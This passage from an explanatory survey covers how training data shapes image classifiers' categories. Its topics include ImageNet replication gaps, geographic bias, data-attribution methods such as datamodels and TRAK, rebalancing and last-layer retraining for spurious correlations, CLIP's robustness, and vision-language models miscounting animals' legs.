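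Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the matched ones, so the new pictures were less clear. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to a different cause, which is that the new set has more photographs with several objects. The two explanations may overlap, because workers might be less likely to select a picture in which the named object appears alongside others. Neither explanation weakens the comparison between the three new test sets, where accuracy rose with the workers' agreement.

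### Choosing pictures by their captions

Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested the effect of selecting pictures by their captions alone. They searched LAION, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for ImageNet's classes, and kept a picture if its caption contained a name of the class and was close in meaning to the class's definition. The resulting set, LAIONet, has 822,000 pictures in 915 classes.

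Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. In almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less similar to one another than ImageNet's, and networks tended to do worse in classes where LAIONet was more varied. CLIP's accuracy differed by only 2 points between the two sets, so LAIONet's pictures don't seem to be harder in general.

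Shirali and Hardt explain the difference by what a selector can know. A caption such as "our new terrier" doesn't reveal the dog's pose, the lighting or the background, so choosing by caption can't favour particular versions of these. In their notation, if X is the image, T its text and S the decision to select it, then

p(X | T, S) = p(X | T)

A decision based only on the text adds no information about the image beyond what the text already gives. This no longer holds when a worker looks at the picture, because the decision can then depend on anything in it.

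To test this, they took the original captions of ImageNet photographs and searched LAION for pictures with nearly the same captions. These pictures were also more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes. In Recht and colleagues' test sets, too, pictures within a class were less alike when workers had agreed less. Together these results are good evidence that judging the images narrowed ImageNet's classes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because LAION's makers had also selected pictures based on the images, using CLIP to discard those that didn't fit their captions.

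Some classes are narrow for more accidental reasons. In the validation set, 34 of the 50 "planetarium" photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires.

### Whose homes and objects appear

Web photographs also come from some places much more than others. The effect on recognition is easiest to see with household objects, which differ between countries and between rich and poor homes. The Dollar Street project photographed these objects in homes around the world and recorded each household's income.

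In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries and colleagues tested commercial recognition services on these photographs. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with monthly incomes below $50 than for those with incomes above $3,500, and 15% to 20% lower for homes in Somalia and Burkina Faso than for homes in the United States. Some objects looked different, such as soap in a bar instead of a pump bottle, and others appeared in unfamiliar surroundings, such as a toothbrush outside a bathroom. A category learned mostly from wealthy homes can therefore exclude ordinary examples from poorer ones.

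Ramaswamy and colleagues built GeoDE, a dataset released in 2023, from about 62,000 photographs that people in six regions took of 40 kinds of object, rather than from web searches. Later that year, Richards and colleagues tested nearly 100 models on GeoDE and Dollar Street and found accuracy gaps of 7 to 20 percentage points between regions. The gaps were larger for the best models than for the weakest, so higher accuracy on standard tests had not made recognition more equal across regions.

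A category's limits also depend on who assigns the labels. All the annotators in the 2026 audit of ImageNet had a European background, and Volkov and colleagues warn that the annotators may have missed nuances in classes such as "abaya", a garment worn in parts of the Muslim world.

### Rare classes and rare combinations

A classifier favours classes with more training photographs. If one class has ten times as many as another, the classifier should favour the larger class by ln 10 = 2.30 in log-odds when a picture provides no other evidence. This is about as much as the arm contributed in the earlier dumbbell example. ImageNet mostly avoids this problem because its classes are similar in size.

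The number of photographs doesn't settle how well a network learns a class, however. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, cite earlier work in which some small classes had higher accuracy than large ones. They looked instead for rare kinds of picture within each class. Using CLIP, they described every photograph by 20 attributes, such as colour, material and shape, and ranked the values of each attribute by how common they were in the class. The scarcity of a photograph is the sum of its 20 ranks:

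scarcity(x) = Σ_a rank_a(x)

If white is the third most common colour among a dataset's dogs, a white dog with the most common value for each of the other 19 attributes has a scarcity of 3 + 19 = 22. ImageNet photographs averaged 124.6.

Across 12 datasets, accuracy fell as the total rarity of an image's attributes rose, though a single rare attribute did not consistently lower it. A white dog, for example, may be easy to recognise in a common pose and setting but harder when these are unusual too. Blurred or mislabelled pictures may explain part of the effect, since CLIP could also give them unusual descriptions.

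### Recognising which dataset a picture came from

Large image collections cover the visual world unevenly, so a classifier can learn to tell which one a photograph came from. Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that a classifier could do this quite accurately for the datasets of that time. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, studied three much larger collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A ConvNeXt they trained on a million pictures from each identified the source of new pictures with 82.0% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

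To find out what gave the source away, they removed different kinds of information and trained a new classifier each time.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object categories | 69.8% |
| One-sentence description | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
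| Average colour only | 48.5% |

A written description contains no traces of file compression or image size, so the collections must differ in what their pictures show. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and people, and its pictures are darker overall, while DataComp has many digital graphics. Outlines and distances also show which objects are present, so the table can't fully separate differences in shape from differences in content.

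These collections don't sort their pictures into classes, so the experiment doesn't measure how much such differences alter any one category. The effect could be large if most of a category's photographs came from a single source, because a network could then use that source's traits as evidence for the class. The traits also carry over to generated pictures. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each collection, a classifier identified which model had made each picture with 77.6% accuracy.

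## Changing the training data to change the category

Datasets such as ImageNet and LAIONet differ in many ways at once, so comparing them rarely shows which difference matters. A more direct test is to change the training data, train again and measure what the new network does differently. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet's photographs, and a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted versions relied much more on shape. Other researchers have traced the effect of much smaller changes, down to a few dozen photographs.

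### Datamodels

Removing one photograph and retraining once reveals little, because random differences between training runs usually matter more than the photograph. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) averaged out this noise by training a huge number of networks. For a chosen picture x, the method works like this:

1. Draw a random half of the training photographs and train a network on it.
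2. Record the network's margin on x, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. A positive margin means the label is right.
3. Repeat with many other random halves.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the margin from the list of photographs in each half.

The formula, called a datamodel, is a simple sum. If S′ is the set of photographs used for training, then

predicted margin on x = θ_0 + Σ_{i in S′} θ_i

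where θ_i is the estimated effect of including photograph i. The fit minimises the average squared error plus λ Σ|θ_i|, a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, since most photographs should have little bearing on x.

In an invented example, x shows a dumbbell on a floor. The training photographs are A, another dumbbell on a floor, B, a dumbbell in someone's hand, and C, a barbell on a floor. Networks trained on each pair give these margins on x:

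| Trained on | Margin on x |
|---|---|
| A and B | 2.5 |
| A and C | 1.0 |
| B and C | −0.5 |

With θ_0 = 0, only the weights θ_A = 2, θ_B = 0.5 and θ_C = −1 fit all three results. They predict a margin of 1.5 after training on all three photographs, which nobody has tried. They also show that the label of x depends mostly on A, since the label becomes wrong when A is left out of the training data.

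Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of these pictures, at about 17 seconds each, and used the same networks for every test picture. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. This is partly because some pictures are easy whichever half a network trains on, but the predictions also worked well for individual pictures.

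The researchers then removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen pictures and retrained. The predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96, although the datamodels had been fitted only to random halves of the training set. For each of 300 test pictures, they looked for the smallest set of training pictures whose removal would make the model mislabel it. Removing at most 250 training pictures, or 0.5% of the training set, was enough for about half of the test pictures, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Retraining confirmed more than 90% of these estimates. Mislabeling training pictures had a stronger effect than removing them, and mislabeling 35 was enough for half of the test pictures.

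This is strong evidence that particular photographs cause particular predictions. But the removed pictures were the most damaging to remove that the method could find, and pictures with large weights tended to look very similar to x, with some being near-duplicates. So the results don't mean that a whole category depends on a few dozen photographs.

### TRAK, a cheaper approximation

Few people can train 300,000 networks, and for large models it is out of the question. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate the same influences from 100 networks or fewer. For every photograph, they compute how the network's output would change if each of its weights moved slightly. This gradient can have millions of entries, so they compress it by multiplying it by a random matrix. They then treat the network as a linear model of these compressed gradients, for which statisticians have long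 had a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. In simplified form, the influence of training photograph i on picture x is

τ_i = g(x)ᵀ (GᵀG)⁻¹ g_i (1 − p_i)

Here g(x) and g_i are the compressed gradients, G contains those of all the training photographs, and p_i is the probability the network gives to photograph i's label. A photograph has a large influence if training on it moves the weights in a direction that affects the output for x and p_i is well below 1. The same factor (1 − p_i) shrinks training steps as p_i approaches 1. TRAK then averages over several networks and sets the smallest scores to zero.

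With 100 networks, TRAK was about as good as datamodels fitted to 50,000 networks at finding pictures whose removal changed CIFAR-10 predictions. Its scores for single pictures are much less exact. Their rank correlation with the datamodel weights was only 0.26, though the older methods in the same comparison scored 0.03 or less. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this pattern. Treating the network as linear introduces substantial error but still separates very influential examples from unimportant ones, while compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation.

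Park and colleagues also trained CLIP-style models on captioned photographs and tested how well they matched a picture with its caption. Removing the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity between picture and caption by 0.36 on average, compared with only 0.11 for removing the 400 examples most similar by CLIP's own measure. The training examples that most resemble a picture are therefore not always the ones that most affect how well the model matches it with its caption.

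### Comparing training procedures with ModelDiff

The same photographs can produce different categories under different training procedures. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) finds such differences by fitting datamodels for two procedures and subtracting the part of the weights the two datamodels share. Principal component analysis of the remainder then picks out groups of test pictures for which one procedure relies on training photographs that the other hardly uses. A person looks at each group, guesses what its pictures have in common, and tests the guess by adding that feature to other pictures.

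The table shows how much each added feature changed the average probability of a label, in percentage points. The first two rows compare training with and without random crops and flips. The other rows compare networks trained only on Waterbirds with networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Added feature | Label | One procedure | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | More than +10 (crops and flips) | +1 (neither) |
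| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 (crops and flips) | +2 (neither) |
| Yellow square | Landbird | +12 (Waterbirds only) | −4 (pretrained) |
| Human face | Landbird | −1 (Waterbirds only) | +4 (pretrained) |

The spider web and polka dots support the earlier suspicion that random crops strengthen the influence of surroundings and texture. The networks trained with crops and flips relied more on a spurious feature even though they were more accurate (89% against 81%). Pretraining removed one spurious feature and added another. The effects are modest, and a web drawn across a whole picture is unusual, but ModelDiff found these features without anyone having to suspect them first.

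### Rebalancing Waterbirds

When researchers already suspect that a classifier relies on a particular feature, they can weaken that feature's association with the label. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water. Sagawa and colleagues sampled each of the four combinations of bird and background equally often, so that the background no longer predicted the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 63.7% to 88.0%. Since the photographs stayed the same, this is good evidence that the uneven mix of birds and backgrounds had caused much of the classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

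The researchers' main method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), adjusts the proportions during training. If L_g is the average loss on group g, it looks for the network weights that achieve

min max_g L_g

so that only the group with the highest loss counts. In practice, each group has a weight, which the procedure multiplies by exp(η × loss) before rescaling all the weights to sum to 1. With η = 0.1, a group whose loss is 1 higher than another's gains about 11% in relative weight at each step.

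This fails if the network memorises the rare pictures, because the loss then falls to nearly zero in every group and no group needs priority. In the task of telling blond from dark hair, group DRO with standard settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorisation, either by heavily penalising large network weights or by stopping training early. The table shows the results after they tuned these settings for each method. Its averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

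| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Hair colour, average | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Average accuracy falls because the background helps classify most pictures in a set with the original proportions. Both methods also require someone to choose the suspected feature in advance and label it in every training photograph.

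### Retraining only the final layer

A network that fails on waterbirds on land might never have learned what waterbirds look like, or it might have learned this but given the background more weight. To distinguish these cases, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. They then replaced its final layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird type and background. This changes the class weights but leaves the penultimate features φ(x) unchanged.

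Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO's 91.4%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The features needed to recognise the birds must therefore have been in φ(x) already, with too little weight in the final layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that group DRO's gains also come largely from better final-layer weights rather than better features.

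Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background, without retraining the networks. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Training pictures | Birds on land and water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
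| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even when the background had always matched the label in training, the network recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The last row also shows that a background can cause errors in a network that could not have learned to associate it with either label, so not every error on the original pictures comes from the 95% association.

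However, these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many birds, so they may not have learned the bird features from Waterbirds. Results from Shah and colleagues give this some support, since their networks averaged 89.1% on Waterbirds with pretraining and only 63.9% without it. Kirichenko and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on pretraining. They used pictures of a digit stacked above a car or truck, like those in the earlier work on simplicity bias. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new final layer could distinguish the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on the vehicles alone. The few exceptions were enough for the network to learn the harder vehicle features, though it still relied mainly on the digit.

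### Where a new final layer is not enough

When the digit matched the label every time, the vehicle features were much harder to recover. A new final layer can only reweight what earlier layers have learned, and those layers had apparently learned too little about the vehicles. Retraining the final layer also had a limited effect on texture bias. Retraining only that layer on repainted ImageNet photographs raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

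Another problem is that medical datasets can lack the pictures needed for a balanced set. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) studied photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases but none of the malignant ones had coloured patches stuck to the skin. The researchers therefore pasted patches into some malignant pictures to build the balanced set and the test set.

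| Test pictures | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The network found many more of the malignant lesions but also wrongly flagged more benign lesions that had no patch. Heatmaps suggested that some units responded to the lesion when it appeared alone and to the patch when there was one. If a unit mixes core and spurious features like this, the final layer can't keep one and discard the other. SpuFix also works on the final layer's inputs, so it should have the same problem.

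The 98.6% in the last row is suspiciously high. The retrained network recognised malignant lesions better with a patch than without one, although no real malignant case had a patch. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones and to treat the pasted ones as a sign of cancer, which would mean the balanced set replaced one spurious feature with another.

### Larger captioned datasets

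Rebalancing a dataset requires knowing which feature to balance. A larger and more varied training set might weaken many accidental associations at once, and CLIP's high accuracy on ObjectNet suggests that this can work. But CLIP learned from far more pictures than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, from different pictures, from captions instead of class labels, and with a different loss.

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these differences separately. Models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs did not gain CLIP's robustness, meaning its ability to stay accurate on new kinds of pictures. Changing the source of the pictures from ImageNet to YFCC made a substantial difference to robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of pictures explains most of CLIP's robustness, while the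 number of pictures, the captions and the loss explain little or none. Captions still help indirectly because they make it easy to collect varied pictures, which fits Shirali and Hardt's finding that selecting pictures by caption produces more varied classes. However, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

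Varied pictures can also share a bias, since most photographs of ducks on the web probably show water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on the Waterbirds dataset. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. It presumably learned these associations from its 400 million captioned training pictures.

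CounterAnimal, a dataset that Wang and colleagues released in 2024, tests such habits on real photographs. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature-observation app iNaturalist, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass (*SwordBench*, 2026). Every CLIP model tested in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) was less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds, by more than 5%. For some models, the gap remained even with a method meant to separate the animal from its surroundings, so the background can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show reliance on the background. It attributes many of the errors to the animal's size, the camera's viewpoint or confusion between similar species. CounterAnimal therefore shows that CLIP has trouble with some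 unusual photographs, but it probably overstates the role of backgrounds.

*From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP on 50 of the accompaniments that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet, along with newly discovered ones, and found it more robust to these spurious features than classifiers with an ordinary linear final layer. Larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. But training on captions also gave CLIP more trouble with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with words written in the picture.

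### Animals with an extra leg

A model that answers questions about pictures may correctly recognise a five-legged dog as a dog and still answer that it has four legs. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models counted the legs correctly 2.1% of the time on average, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the animal's usual number.

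Newer models do better. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on VLMBias, the 2025 test set. That figure isn't directly comparable with 2.1%, because VLMBias also includes logos, flags and other pictures. *SABRE* also reports results for six 2026 models on its own pictures of objects with the wrong number of parts, which were limited to pictures that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong. The models scored 14% to 26%, but because of that selection, the scores don't show how often models fail on such pictures in general.

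*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) gives a better estimate because the researchers didn't select pictures by how difficult they were for a model. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They did this much more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

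The picture seems to trigger this habit more than the wording does. Asking about "the animal" instead of "the parrot" made almost no difference, but blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. A warning that some pictures had been altered also added 4.3 points. Letting four of the open models reason before answering added 3.8 points.

These results may not hold for the strongest current systems. CounterCount tested its two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, without reasoning, and neither 2026 study includes models released in autumn 2026.

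Changing the training data can reduce the error, at least for the attribute in the new examples. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two older versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on the animals in VLMBias rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method. Gains on the other objects in the set were smaller and less consistent. The models had learned to count legs better but not to check other familiar details against the picture.
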